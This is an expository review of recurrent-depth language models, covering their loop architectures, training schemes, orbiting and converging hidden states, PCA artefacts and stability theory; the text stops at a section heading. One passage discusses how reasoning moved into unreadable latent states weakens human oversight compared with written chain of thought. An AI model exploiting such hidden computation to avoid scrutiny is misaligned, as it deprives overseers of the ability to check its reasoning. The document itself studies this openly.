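# What the hidden states of recurrent-depth language models do across iterations

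## How a recurrent-depth language model works, and what is in dispute

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Most language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector of a few thousand numbers and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. The vector at one position between two layers is called a hidden state. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the hidden state at the last position into next-token probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again at the first layer.

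In an ordinary transformer, every layer has its own weights and runs once per token, so the number of layers fixes the amount of computation per token. The common way around this limit is chain of thought, in which the model writes out intermediate steps as text and each written token adds another pass through the layers. A recurrent-depth language model, or looped model, instead applies one block of layers many times within a single pass. The extra computation produces a series of hidden states for each token, but no text. Researchers disagree about whether this series is step-by-step reasoning (as in a written chain of thought), the gradual refinement of a single answer, or something else.

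### Huginn, from prompt to prediction

Much of the argument concerns one model, Huginn-0125, which Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained from scratch on about 800 billion tokens of web text, scientific writing, code and mathematics. It has 3.5 billion parameters and takes its name from a raven in Norse mythology whose name means "thought". Its layers form three groups: a prelude P that runs once, a recurrent block R that repeats, and a coda C that runs once at the end. For a prompt x and a chosen number of iterations r, the whole computation is

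    e = P(x)
    s_0 ~ N(0, σ²I)
    s_i = R(e, s_{i-1})   for i = 1, ..., r
    p = C(s_r)

The prelude looks up a vector for each token and runs two transformer layers over these vectors. Its output e holds one vector of width 5,280 per token. The second line fills a starting state s_0, of the same size as e, with random noise. Each iteration is one complete pass through the recurrent block. It concatenates the previous state with e, and a learned matrix (the adapter) compresses the resulting 10,560 numbers per token to 5,280. Four transformer layers process the result, and a normalisation step rescales their output to give the next state. After r iterations, the coda applies two more layers to the last state and converts the result into probabilities over 65,536 tokens.

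A token's latent state, written s_i, is its vector after iteration i, and its latent trajectory is the sequence of these vectors from the first iteration to the last. All four layers in the block contain attention, so at every iteration a token's new state depends on the states of the tokens before it.

Huginn has only eight distinct layers, but a pass with r iterations runs through 2 + 4r + 2 of them, which comes to 132 at r = 32. The recurrent block holds about 1.5 billion of the parameters, roughly as many as the prelude and coda together. (The remaining half billion are token embeddings.)

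The block does not receive the iteration number. Geiping and colleagues found that a version that did receive it could not extrapolate to iteration counts outside its training. Without that number, R is the same function at every iteration, and any difference between iterations has to come from the state. If a model worked through a problem in steps, its state would therefore have to contain some record of which step comes next.

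Input injection means feeding the encoded prompt e into the block again at every iteration. Geiping and colleagues explain it by analogy with gradient descent, which minimises a function by repeatedly taking small steps downhill. To fit a variable to some data, gradient descent has to use the data at every step. If the data only set the starting point, the result would depend only on that starting point. Injection at every iteration, together with the random starting state, is meant to make the loop path-independent, so that it reaches the same limiting behaviour from different starting states.

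Some later models leave out input injection, which matters for almost every experiment on these systems. Huginn uses a re-read loop, in which every update receives the prompt again. Models without input injection use a carry loop, in which the prompt enters only once, as the initial state, so anything an iteration erases from the states is lost to all later iterations. Damaging a state halfway through should therefore have different effects in the two kinds of loop, whatever computation the loop performs.

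### What the training asks for

For each training step, Geiping and colleagues drew the number of iterations, r, at random from a distribution with a mean of about 32. Most draws fell below the mean, and a few were far above it. They computed the usual next-token prediction loss only on the output after the last iteration. All sequences in a micro-batch shared one value of r, so training did not assign more iterations to harder tokens.

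To save memory, they also sent gradients, which determine how each weight changes, back through only the last eight iterations. When r was 32, the first 24 iterations received no gradient through the chain of states. Their computation still changes during training, because all iterations share their weights, and the prelude still learns, because its output enters each of the last eight. But the gradient never directly reinforces a computation for helping more than eight iterations later. A chain of reasoning spread over twenty iterations would have to develop from shorter ones that the gradient covers. That is possible, since a procedure learned on short runs may carry over to long ones, but it is not guaranteed.

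No term in this loss rewards convergence. Deep equilibrium models, an earlier family of looped networks, are trained with an objective that pushes the trajectory to a fixed point, a state that another iteration leaves unchanged. Huginn's objective applies only indirect pressure. Because r is random and the block does not receive it, the coda has to make a good prediction from whatever state the loop stops in. A fixed point meets this requirement, but so does a state that keeps circling, provided that the coda maps every point of the circle to the same prediction. Training therefore allowed both convergence and its absence, which is part of why the trajectories were worth plotting.

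Training did not guarantee that the loop would do anything useful. Geiping and colleagues succeeded on their third run. In the first, they used normalisation layers without learned parameters and added the state to e instead of using a learned adapter. The loss soon stopped falling, and they found that the correlation between the hidden states of different tokens had gone to 1.0. Each iteration mixed the tokens a little further, until the model produced the same state for every token in the sequence.

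For the second attempt, they rescaled the embeddings, switched to the learned adapter and returned to a conventional placement of the normalisation layers. Token correlation again rose sharply at the start but fell back after 150 steps. However, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts held-out text, was the same at 1 iteration as at 32. Early in training, the model had learned to ignore the incoming state, and it never escaped this local minimum.

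The third run normalised the vectors both before and after each attention and feed-forward step and used a lower learning rate. In that run, perplexity improved with more iterations. The earlier problems had not appeared in small test models, where every normalisation scheme worked about equally well. The second run is the more instructive of the two failures for interpreting trajectories, because one could still plot the path of the model's states, but that path would have no bearing on its output.

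### Ouro, Parcae and the retrofitted models

Three other groups of looped models appear often in the literature. They differ from Huginn in ways that limit how far a finding about one applies to another. The layer counts and trained iterations below come from *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026), which compares all four.

| Model | Layers looped | Trained iterations | Input injection | Loss on intermediate states |
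| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huginn-0125 | 4, between 2 and 2 | random, mean about 32 | yes | no |
| Ouro 1.4B / 2.6B | all 24 / all 48 | 4 | no | yes, after every iteration |
| Parcae | the middle third (2, 4 or 6) | random, mean 8 | yes | no |
| Retrofitted Llama, OLMo-2, TinyLlama | 6 or 8, between 4 and 4 | random, mean 32 | yes | no |

Ouro, described in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), differs most from the other models. It is a carry loop with no prelude or coda, so the token embeddings enter the loop directly and the vocabulary matrix can be applied to the state after any iteration. Zhu and colleagues trained it on 7.7 trillion tokens, far more than were used for Huginn. They began with eight iterations, but loss spikes and oscillating gradients led them to use four for the rest of training.

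What sets Ouro apart most is its loss. After each iteration t the model makes a next-token prediction, with error ℓ_t, and a small extra component, the exit gate, assigns a probability p_t to stopping there. For each token, training minimises

    Σ_t p_t ℓ_t − β H(p)

where H(p) is the entropy of the stopping probabilities, a measure of how evenly they spread over the four iterations, and β sets how much that spread counts. Without the second term, Zhu and colleagues explain, the gate would put all its weight on the last iteration: later iterations predict better, so they attract more weight, so they receive more training and get better still. In a second stage they froze the language model and trained the gate alone to stop when another iteration no longer reduced the error by much. Whether the resulting exits follow the difficulty of the text is contested; *Enabling Dynamic Computation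 in Looped LMs* (2026) reports that they mostly do not.

Ouro's training pushes every intermediate state to predict the next token, which matters for the dispute about reasoning. If the second of Ouro's four states decodes to a draft of the final answer, that draft is a result of the training objective. Finding such a draft in Huginn would be more informative, because its training never applied a loss to a state in the middle of a run. Some training runs were short, however, and these trained the coda to decode states after only a few iterations.

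Parcae came out of an attempt to stop looped models from blowing up during training. Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, split the update into a linear part and a remainder:

    s_{i+1} = A s_i + B e + R̄(s_i, e)

The matrix A controls how much of the old state carries over into the next one. Earlier designs allowed A to amplify the state, and the runs that diverged were the ones in which A began to amplify it. Parcae restricts A to a diagonal matrix with entries below 1, so the linear part always shrinks the old state. This guarantee does not cover the remainder R̄, which contains the attention and feed-forward layers, so it does not prove that the states settle. Prairie and colleagues also drew a separate r for every sequence and sent gradients back through half the mean number of iterations.

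McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*, built the retrofitted models from small, ordinary pretrained transformers by removing some layers and looping others. From TinyLlama, whose 22 layers they number from 0, they kept layers 0–3 as the prelude, 10–17 as the recurrent block and 18–21 as the coda, and dropped layers 4–9. They then trained the looped model further, using Huginn's method of sampling r at random and its eight-iteration limit on gradients. Because the looped layers were first trained to run only once per forward pass, they may well behave differently from layers trained in a loop from the start.

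### Two accounts of the loop

In the first account, called latent chain of thought, successive iterations compute successive steps of a solution, and intermediate results appear before the final one. If a prompt asks for (3 + 4) × 5, for example, some iteration would leave a 7 in the state, and a later iteration would multiply it by 5 to get 35.

The rival account is iterative refinement, in which every iteration improves an estimate of the same final output. After the first few iterations the state already encodes a poor guess at the answer, perhaps a spread of plausible numbers, and later iterations shift this guess towards 35. The state need never encode the 7 without also encoding some guess at the answer.

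The researchers who built these models have not clearly distinguished thinking from refinement. Geiping and colleagues write of "thinking" in latent space, but they motivate their design by analogy with gradient descent, a standard example of refinement. Zhu and colleagues combine the two ideas, describing the hidden states as "a latent chain of thought that progressively refines the representation".

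Which account is right matters for oversight. People can check a written chain of thought for mistakes or signs of bad intent. In an appendix to the NeurIPS version of their paper, Geiping and colleagues acknowledge a concern that moving reasoning into latent space brings "costs in model oversight". They add that researchers can analyse the trajectories, that ordinary transformers also compute in unreadable intermediate layers, and that the written reasoning of leading models is becoming harder to interpret. Blayney and colleagues call the loss of control and interpretability a clear negative outcome that the field must avoid.

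Ordinary layers also perform serial computation that doesn't appear in the output text, but a loop lets the user run as much of it per token as they like. An overseer loses little by not seeing the intermediate states if they are rough drafts of the token the model is about to print, but loses more if they are a sequence of steps that never appears in the text.

The two accounts make different predictions for the four kinds of evidence researchers have gathered. To decode an intermediate state, researchers use a lens, a method that turns the state into scores over the vocabulary.

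| Evidence | Latent chain of thought predicts | Iterative refinement predicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trajectories | Distinct moves as steps are completed; more steps keep the state moving for longer | Moves that shrink towards a limit |
| Decoding | The intermediate result shows up first, the final answer only afterwards | The final answer or its close competitors show up early and gain probability |
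| Interventions | Swapping the intermediate result for another changes the final answer to match | A disturbed state drifts back to the same answer while the prompt keeps entering |
| Accuracy | Failure on an n-step problem until r allows n steps, and a higher threshold for longer problems | Gradual gains that level off, with no threshold tied to the number of steps |

Few of these predictions are decisive alone. A trajectory that comes to rest fits refinement, but it also fits a chain that has finished its last step. Gradient descent with too large a step size circles its target, so the orbits that Geiping and colleagues plotted are not by themselves evidence against refinement or proof of a chain. Accuracy is also ambiguous evidence, because problems with more steps tend to be harder in other ways too, and a refining process may need longer to settle when a problem is harder.

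Decoding mostly fails by missing values that are present. If a lens finds no 7, the state may still hold one in a form that the lens cannot read. If the lens does find a 7, its location matters too. Huginn runs four layers per iteration, and Ouro runs 24 or 48, which may be enough to compute both the 7 and the 35 within one iteration and then repeat the whole calculation in the next with somewhat better inputs. An intermediate result that appears and disappears within every iteration is part of refinement, and it counts as latent chain of thought only if it survives into a later iteration that uses it.

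Interventions come closest to settling the dispute because they test whether later computation depends on the intermediate result. If an experimenter replaced the 7 with an 8 halfway through and the model answered 40, that would be hard to explain without a chain. If the model instead recovered the original answer, the result would be more ambiguous in a re-read loop, where the model could recompute the 7 from the injected prompt. The number of iterations it takes to recover helps distinguish the two explanations. A chain that has to start over should need about as many iterations as it had already used, whereas the number for a refining process should depend on how far the disturbance pushed the state.

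Both accounts can also be true of the same model. A loop might carry out two or three successive steps in its first iterations and refine the result in the rest, or it might fit one account on arithmetic and the other on trivia. A finding on one task is therefore weak evidence about the loop in general.

Some descriptions of looped models go further and suggest that the models search, meaning that they try out several lines of thought. The closest Geiping and colleagues come to claiming this is hoping that many iterations would allow "the deep exploration of multiple directions simultaneously". This hope appears in a section on motivation, and they label that section's goals aspirational in the checklist for the NeurIPS version.

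Evidence for a chain is not enough to call the process search. The states must also represent at least two candidate partial solutions, something in the loop must evaluate them, and that evaluation must determine which candidate later iterations develop and which they drop. An experimenter could test this by altering the evaluation without changing the candidates and checking whether the loop switches to the other candidate. A lens that shows probability on two answers, with one fading over the iterations, is far from enough evidence, because every language model spreads probability over several tokens, and refining a single estimate would produce the same pattern.

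## Converging, circling and drifting states: the original plots and later counts

Geiping and colleagues plotted Huginn's latent trajectories in two ways. For the first, they ran the loop for 128 iterations, treated the last state s_128 as an approximate limit, and computed the distance ‖s_i − s_128‖ for every earlier state. They plotted these distances as a heat map with one row per token and one column per iteration. If a token settles early, its row changes colour quickly and then stops changing.

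This distance reaches zero at iteration 128 however the state behaves, so a state that drifts steadily to the end produces much the same row as one that converges slowly. A circling state is easier to spot because its distance falls and rises again on each lap. The map's reference point, the state at iteration 128, is also one that training rarely reached. By the formula that set the number of iterations in training, fewer than one training step in 500 ran that long.

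The second kind of picture uses principal component analysis (PCA). A latent state has 5,280 coordinates, too many to draw, so PCA replaces them with a few new axes. It subtracts the average of all the points, finds the direction along which they spread out most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of the points' covariance matrix. Geiping and colleagues pooled the states of all tokens in a sequence, computed one set of axes for the pool, and plotted individual tokens along the first six. Each token gets three two-dimensional panels, which plot axis 1 against 2, 3 against 4, and 5 against 6. The points get brighter with each iteration, and a red dot marks their centre of mass.

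Because the pool contains every token, the first axes partly reflect how tokens differ from one another. Tokens from the system prompt (the instructions placed before the user's message) separate clearly from the rest on the first two axes. The swirls of an individual token are visible only after zooming in.

### The examples

The hidden states of many plotted tokens converge. In a question about Goethe's *Faust*, for example, the states for the word pieces in the middle of "Goethe" each move to a point and stay there.

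The best-known orbit comes from a problem in GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. Claire makes a 3-egg omelette every morning, and the task is to find how many dozens of eggs she will eat in four weeks. The state at the token "3" soon begins to circle in all three panels. Geiping and colleagues also found an orbit at "makes" in the same sentence. They report that orbits are common on words like "makes" and "thinks", which they describe as determining the structure of the response.

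In a third prompt, a user asks for help making a bomb out of household items and adds that someone at school "really wronged me". The state at "wrong" (the tokenizer splits off the "ed") drifts noticeably in a single direction, a pattern called a "slider" in the paper. On the distance map, convergence is especially slow across "really wronged", and the distance for "school" goes up and down. The three dots that end the message are identical tokens, but their rows on the map differ, so the way a state converges must depend on context as well as on the token.

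The original plots tested path independence by overlaying trajectories from up to five random starting states, in some cases along the first 40 PCA directions. From every start, the state quickly reached the same fixed point or the same orbit. This makes the patterns better candidates for a computation about the prompt than shapes that changed with the initial noise would be. However, the check was visual and covered only a few tokens from three prompts. Restarts that share an orbit also need not be in the same state at the same iteration. If two restarts circled half a lap apart, their curves would coincide, but the coda would receive different states when the loop stopped.

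### What the orbits and sliders might be for

Geiping and colleagues wrote that the model "deliberated" much more on key parts of the question and on the start of its response. They measured that the states at those tokens take longer to approach s_128. Calling this deliberation implies that the extra iterations contribute to the output. One could test this by stopping the loop before the state for "wrong" has settled and checking whether the model still refuses to help with the bomb, but they report no such experiment.

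They suggested that the model could use the drift in sliders to count iterations. Such a count could provide the record of progress that a chain of distinct steps would need. They did not test whether any later computation uses the drift. The model also could not count indefinitely this way, because the normalisation at the end of each iteration keeps all states at roughly the same length, so a state cannot keep moving in a straight line.

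They compared the orbits to periodic patterns in small transformers trained on arithmetic, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had analysed in 2022. Those networks learned to add numbers modulo a prime by placing each number at an angle on a circle and adding the angles. The resemblance is loose, because the position on the circle in those networks changes with the input number, whereas Huginn's state moves around its orbit while the input stays the same. Supporting the comparison would require replacing the 3 with other numbers and showing that the size, speed or phase of the orbit changes in a regular way. The paper does not include that test either.

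Another difficulty for the arithmetic interpretation is that a token's state depends only on the text up to and including that token. At "3", that text is the system prompt and the words "Claire makes a 3". The orbit there cannot be the calculation of the answer, because the eggs, the dozens and the four weeks come later in the problem. It could still store the number for later tokens to use.

The paper is also slightly inconsistent about where orbits occur. One caption restricts them to mathematical reasoning and "thinking tokens" and excludes trivia questions, while the main text says they "extend far beyond arithmetic". Path independence is the only one of these proposals that the authors checked.

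The later NeurIPS version keeps the plots and repeats the three interpretations almost word for word. Geiping and colleagues moved path independence to an appendix and added to one caption that the model refused the bomb request "after deliberating the semantics of the question". In the conclusion's list of observed behaviours, they replaced path independence with the "emergence of structured thinking in latent space", a stronger claim based on the same plots.

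In the one relevant new experiment, on stability, they ran Huginn for up to 1,024 iterations on the ARC challenge set, a multiple-choice science test. Accuracy stayed between 37.0% and 37.9% from 32 iterations onwards, which they take as evidence of "a genuinely stable iterative algorithm". The result does show that performance doesn't break down over many iterations, but it can't show whether the states have settled, because the coda may give the same answer for every state in an orbit.

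### How common the patterns are

A few chosen tokens cannot show how often a pattern occurs, so Blayney and colleagues wrote a program to classify trajectories and ran it on every token in the GSM8K test set. For each token, they ran 128 iterations and computed the cosine similarity c_i between the state after iteration i and the final state. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

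The program fits a straight line to the series of similarities and subtracts it. It then fades out both ends of what remains and applies a Fourier transform, which splits a curve into oscillations of different frequencies, and picks the strongest one. Finally it goes down this list and assigns the first label that fits:

    fixed point   at least 90% of the c_i are 0.95 or higher
    orbit         the strongest oscillation swings c_i by at least 0.05
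                  and completes at least two cycles
    slider        the fitted line rises by more than 0.05 over the series
    unknown       anything else

They found that the system prompt made a large difference, so they tried several. The "long persona" prompt was used for the original orbit plots. It is several paragraphs long and introduces Huginn as an assistant "who embodies careful thought and deliberation". A padded variant replaces every token of that prompt with a meaningless padding token, to test whether length alone has an effect. The "short math" prompt is a single sentence about helping users with mathematical reasoning. Geiping and colleagues had used it when they measured GSM8K accuracy.

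| Model | System prompt | Tokens without a fixed point | Orbits | Sliders | Questions with at least one such token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huginn | long persona | 0.14% | 0.13% | 0.00% | 2.81% |
| Huginn | long persona, padded | 0.05% | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.83% |
| Huginn | none | 0.02% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.76% |
| Huginn | short math | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.45% |
| Retrofitted Llama | none | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.08% |
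| Retrofitted Llama | any of the other three | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

With the persona prompt, 37 of the 1,319 test questions contain a token that fails to reach a fixed point, and 33 contain an orbit. Without a system prompt, these counts drop to 10 and 7. In retrofitted Llama, one question contains an orbit, and only without a system prompt.

Blayney and colleagues advise caution about the exact rates. They had no external standard for what counts as an orbit, so they adjusted the thresholds by hand until the labels matched what they saw in the trajectories. Other settings gave considerably different rates. Across the settings they tried, however, failure to reach a fixed point was rare, and the long persona prompt made it more common.

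The labels also depend on the thresholds. A cosine similarity of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees, which for vectors of equal length is a gap of almost a third of that length. A state could circle for ever within that distance of its final position and still count as having reached a fixed point. The table therefore counts only large orbits, and small ones may be more common. The slider label, by contrast, can include too many states. It requires the similarity to rise over the series, which also happens when a state converges late, so some of the few sliders may be tokens that converge slowly.

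Even with these reservations, the effect of the prompt is hard to reconcile with the idea that orbits carry out arithmetic. The same 1,319 problems produce orbits in 33 questions after the persona prompt, but in only 5 after the prompt that explicitly asks for mathematical reasoning. Length explains little of this difference, since padding of the same length produces orbits in only 3 questions. Something in the wording of the persona prompt triggers the orbits, but nobody has yet identified it.

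The counter hypothesis is also poorly supported. With the persona prompt, only 2 of the questions contain a slider. A counter need not exist at every token, since later tokens could get the count from an earlier one through attention, but each sequence that uses a counter must contain one somewhere. If Huginn counts its iterations, it must normally do so with a drift too small for this program to detect.

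Blayney and colleagues also examined the output of each of the four layers in the recurrent block. In the omelette example, these intermediate states circle too. Over the whole test set, though, tokens with an orbit at one layer often had a fixed point at another, so a token's label can depend on which layer is examined. No token had both an orbit and a slider.

They then tracked attention patterns through 128 iterations on the question with the largest orbit. The share of attention heads that concentrate on the first token fluctuated somewhat. Measures of how widely attention spreads and how much of it lands on a few tokens hardly changed. If the orbit were a series of different operations, one might expect attention to change too. But these measures are averages over heads and tokens, so a single circling token would barely affect them.

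### How a PCA plot can mislead

A two-dimensional plot of a path through 5,280 dimensions leaves out most of the directions in which the path can move. A closed loop in one panel may hide a steady drift in a direction that no panel shows, just as a corkscrew looks like a circle when seen end-on. The distance map helps with this problem because it uses all 5,280 coordinates. If each panel is scaled to fit its own trajectory, the plots can also make a tiny wobble around a settled state look as large as a wide orbit.

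Sliders are especially hard to judge by eye. Every trajectory starts from random noise and ends somewhere else, so they all have some overall direction of travel. To tell whether a state is still drifting or has nearly converged, a reader has to see how far apart its last few points are, but these plots show those points as the brightest dots, which often overlap.

A less obvious problem is that PCA produces smooth, regular curves from paths that have no structure at all. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what happens to a random walk, in which every step goes in a random direction regardless of the previous ones. One might expect a formless scribble with its variance spread evenly over the components. For a walk of n steps in a space with many more than n dimensions, they proved instead that

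    share of the variance on component k  =  6 / (π² k²)
    position on component k at step t     ∝  (1/k) cos(π k t / n)

The first component accounts for about 61% of the variance and the second for about 15%. The first six, the number shown in Huginn's main plots, account for roughly 91%. A high share of variance on a few axes therefore doesn't show that a trajectory has a simple structure.

The second formula gives the shapes. A random walk tends to move away from its start, so its early and late points differ most, and the first component runs from one end of the walk to the other. The second component separates the middle from both ends. Plotting these two against each other gives a smooth arc. Higher components swing back and forth more often, and pairs of them trace Lissajous curves, the looping figures a point draws when it swings horizontally and vertically at different rates.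 The curve for components 3 and 4 crosses itself three times, and the curve for 5 and 6 does so ten times. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 random steps in 10,000 dimensions and got almost exactly these curves.

They also analysed two variations that resemble what people look for in looped models. If the walk has a constant drift, over many steps the first component aligns with the drift and the others behave like those of an ordinary random walk. The plot would show a slider, with loops in the remaining panels. If something pulls the walk back towards a centre and the number of dimensions is high, the walk moves outwards until the pull balances the random steps, then wanders at that distance indefinitely. It does not visit the centre of mass marked in the middle of such a plot.

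These results do not show that Huginn's orbits are artefacts. Huginn's loop is deterministic after the random start, so a random walk is a baseline for comparison, not an explanation of the mechanism. Geiping and colleagues also computed their axes from all the tokens in a sequence, whereas the theorem concerns axes fitted to a single path. Counting laps distinguishes orbits from random walks more directly. Over its whole length, a random walk completes half a cycle on the first component and one cycle on the second, so the artefact cannot produce a state that circles many times in the first panel.

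The best evidence that the orbits are real comes from Blayney and colleagues' classifier, which does not use PCA. It works on similarities between full states, requires at least two complete cycles, and still finds orbits in 33 questions under the prompt that Geiping and colleagues used. The PCA artefact is a bigger concern for gentle arcs, single loops in the higher components, and any plot whose axes come from one token's trajectory alone.

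### Whether rare orbits could still matter

Orbits on one token in a thousand could matter if those tokens determine the answer. The "3" in the omelette problem looks like such a token, because misreading it leads to a wrong answer.

Huginn evidently does not need large orbits for most of the problems it solves. Geiping and colleagues gave it the short math system prompt and eight worked examples, and measured an accuracy of 35% to 42% on GSM8K, depending on how strictly they matched the answers. Blayney and colleagues used the same system prompt, though perhaps not the same worked examples, and detected an orbit in 0.4% of the questions. So hundreds of correct answers came from questions in which, as far as anyone can tell, every token settled.

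In the few questions that do contain orbits, a circling "3" can influence the answer only through later tokens that attend to it, and its state would be at a different point on the circle at each iteration. If those tokens used its position on the circle, we would expect them to circle too, but most do not. The rates in the table imply that even in these questions only about one token in twenty orbits, if the questions are of ordinary length. Later tokens may still read the number from some part of the state that stays constant, but in that case the circling itself does not contribute to the answer.

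The argument has gaps because it relies on a classifier that cannot detect small orbits, either in "3" or in the tokens after it. The per-question rates also cover only the tokens of the question. The model does much of its arithmetic in the tokens of its reply, where orbits could be more common.

An experimenter could test this directly by replacing the circling state at "3" with the average of its orbit, holding it there for the remaining iterations, and checking whether the answer changes. The existing data allow an easier test. Of the 33 questions that contain an orbit under the persona prompt, at least 28 contain none under the short one. If orbits help, switching to the short prompt should hurt Huginn's performance more on those questions than on questions that never had an orbit.

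## Why repeated application settles, circles or drifts: theory and its tests

Any rule that keeps acting on its own output can make a state settle, circle or drift, and the rule can be far simpler than Huginn's recurrent block. The simplest useful example is the linear map

    x_{t+1} = A x_t + b

where x is a vector, A is a matrix and b is a constant vector that plays the part of the injected prompt. If the map has a fixed point x*, then x* = A x* + b, and subtracting this from the line above gives

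    x_{t+1} − x* = A (x_t − x*)

The vector b therefore affects only where the fixed point lies. Whether the state reaches that point, and what kind of path it takes, depends on A.

### Spirals, near-orbits and drift

Suppose that A turns every vector by a quarter turn and shrinks it to 0.9 of its length, and that b is (1.81, 0):

    A = [ 0    −0.9 ]
        [ 0.9   0   ]

The fixed point is (1, 0.9). A state that starts one unit to its right, at (2, 0.9), moves to (1, 1.8), then (0.19, 0.9), then (1, 0.171). These three points are above, to the left of and below the fixed point, at distances of 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. The state completes a lap every four steps, and after 32 steps its distance from the fixed point is 0.9³², or 3.4% of the starting distance.

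If the shrinking factor is 0.99 instead, 72% of the distance remains after 32 steps and 28% after 128, when the state has gone round 32 times. Over 128 iterations, the length used in both sets of trajectory plots, such a path looks much like an orbit even though it is converging to a fixed point. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) raises this possibility for real models, where an observed orbit may support computation or may be a slowly decaying mode that outlasts everything else in the state. A longer run would help distinguish a slow spiral from an orbit, because a spiral with a factor of 0.99 has only 0.003% of its initial radius left after 1,024 steps.

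Under a rotation that does not shrink, a state circles forever, and the size of its circle depends on where it started. That doesn't match Huginn, where Geiping and colleagues saw different random starts end up on the same orbit. An orbit that attracts states from both inside and outside (a limit cycle) requires a nonlinear map. A slow spiral could still explain their plots if the early iterations bring the different starts together before the spiral begins.

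A simple example of drift is the one-dimensional map x_{t+1} = x_t + b, which moves the state by b at every step and never stops. Replacing x_t with 0.99 x_t on the right-hand side gives the map a fixed point at 100b, but a state that starts at zero covers only 72% of that distance in 128 steps. A slider may therefore be converging slowly to a distant fixed point.

The eigenvalues of A summarise these cases. A real eigenvalue is the factor by which A stretches vectors along some direction. A complex pair describes a rotation combined with stretching, and the modulus of the pair is the stretching factor (0.9 and 0.99 in the two spirals). The spectral radius ρ(A) is the largest modulus of any eigenvalue. A linear map settles from every starting point if ρ(A) is below 1, and the closer ρ(A) is to 1, the longer settling takes.

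### Local stability and contraction

Huginn's block is not linear, but close to a fixed point its effect on small deviations is approximately multiplication by a matrix, the Jacobian J. Each entry of J gives the change in one number of the new state per small change in one number of the old state. If the spectral radius ρ(J) is below 1 at a fixed point, nearby states approach it, and if ρ(J) is above 1, states move away from it in at least one direction. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) uses this condition in a training method that penalises a large spectral radius.

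The spectral radius describes only the long run. Buehlmaier (2026), in *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers*, illustrates this with the matrix

    [ 0.9   5   ]
    [ 0     0.9 ]

Both eigenvalues are 0.9, as in the fast spiral, but a deviation of size 1 along the second coordinate grows to about 5 after one step and about 19 after ten. It is still about 6 after 32 steps and doesn't fall below 1 until step 55. A hidden state can therefore move far from a fixed point before converging to it, and 32 iterations may be too few to see the return.

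Contraction is a stronger condition that rules out such excursions. A map F is a contraction if there is a number q below 1 such that, for any two states x and y,

    ‖F(x) − F(y)‖ ≤ q ‖x − y‖

A map is a contraction if it shrinks the distance between any two states to at most q times its previous value, for some fixed q below 1. By the Banach fixed-point theorem, such a map has exactly one fixed point and converges to it from any starting state. After t steps, the distance to that point is at most q^t times the initial distance. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) applies the theorem to a looped transformer that multiplies the state by a factor α before passing it to the layers. If the layers stretch the difference between two states by at most a factor λ, the loop is a contraction whenever αλ is below 1. Each update to the state is then at most αλ times as large as the previous one.

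A contraction cannot sustain an orbit. If a state returned to its starting point after k steps, the next state would also return to its own, so the distance between the two would be unchanged. But a contraction multiplies that distance by at most q^k, which is less than 1, so the distance must be zero and the state never moved. Any genuine orbit in Huginn therefore proves that the recurrent block is not a contraction on that prompt. It may still be one on other prompts, because the map depends on the encoded prompt e. Settling doesn't prove contraction, since a map can pull in the states it visits and push others apart.

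Nor does contraction rule out reasoning in steps. Take the problem (3 + 4) × 5 and a state with two slots, u and v, which the loop updates by

    u_{t+1} = 3 + 4
    v_{t+1} = 5 u_t

From any starting state, u is 7 after one iteration, v is 35 after two, and neither changes after that. This is a latent chain of thought, because the second iteration uses a result the first stored in the state. The state still ends at a fixed point. Both eigenvalues of the map's Jacobian are zero, and the map is a contraction with q = 0.5 when v is measured in units of ten.

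The example also shows how quickly a re-read loop can undo an intervention. If an experimenter changes the 7 to an 8 after the first iteration, v becomes 40 and u returns to 7 in the second, and v returns to 35 in the third. Swapping a value in a re-read loop that settles may alter the output only if the loop stops while the effect lasts.

### Each token has its own eigenvalues

The full Jacobian covers all tokens at once, but causal attention, which lets no token read later ones, gives it a simple structure. For two tokens, it is

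    J = [ J_11   0    ]
        [ J_21   J_22 ]

where J_11 and J_22 describe how each token's new state depends on its own old state, and J_21 describes how the second depends on the first. The eigenvalues of such a block-triangular matrix are those of J_11 together with those of J_22. Each token thus has its own set, and J_21 has no direct influence on them. Buehlmaier proved this for any number of tokens and confirmed it numerically on a small network with random weights. The proof needs only causal attention and other operations that treat each position separately, so it carries over to Huginn. For Huginn, however, this is a derivation from the architecture, and so is what follows.

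Although J_21 leaves the eigenvalues alone, it passes movement forward. Let the first token's deviation shrink by a factor of 0.99 per iteration. Let the second token's deviation shrink by 0.5 on its own, but receive a tenth of the first token's deviation each time:

    d1_{t+1} = 0.99 d1_t
    d2_{t+1} = 0.5 d2_t + 0.1 d1_t

The second token's own deviation is practically gone after ten iterations. After that, d2 is about a fifth of d1 and shrinks just as slowly. Similarly, a circling token makes later tokens that attend to it circle with the same period, on a smaller ring if the connection is weak. Many such rings would be too small for the classifier that Blayney and colleagues used to detect. Later tokens don't affect earlier ones, so an orbit at the "3" in the omelette problem must originate at that token or before it.

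If inherited movement were large, tokens late in a text would tend to settle last. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) reports only a weak tendency in Huginn, with a correlation of 0.14 between a token's position and the iteration at which it settles. Later tokens sometimes settle before earlier ones. The check is lenient because it counts a token as settled once its relative change per iteration falls to 2%, and a deviation that shrinks by 1% per iteration can stay below that threshold throughout. Still, the result suggests that large, fast movements at one token seldom keep later tokens moving.

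### What a settled loop still computes

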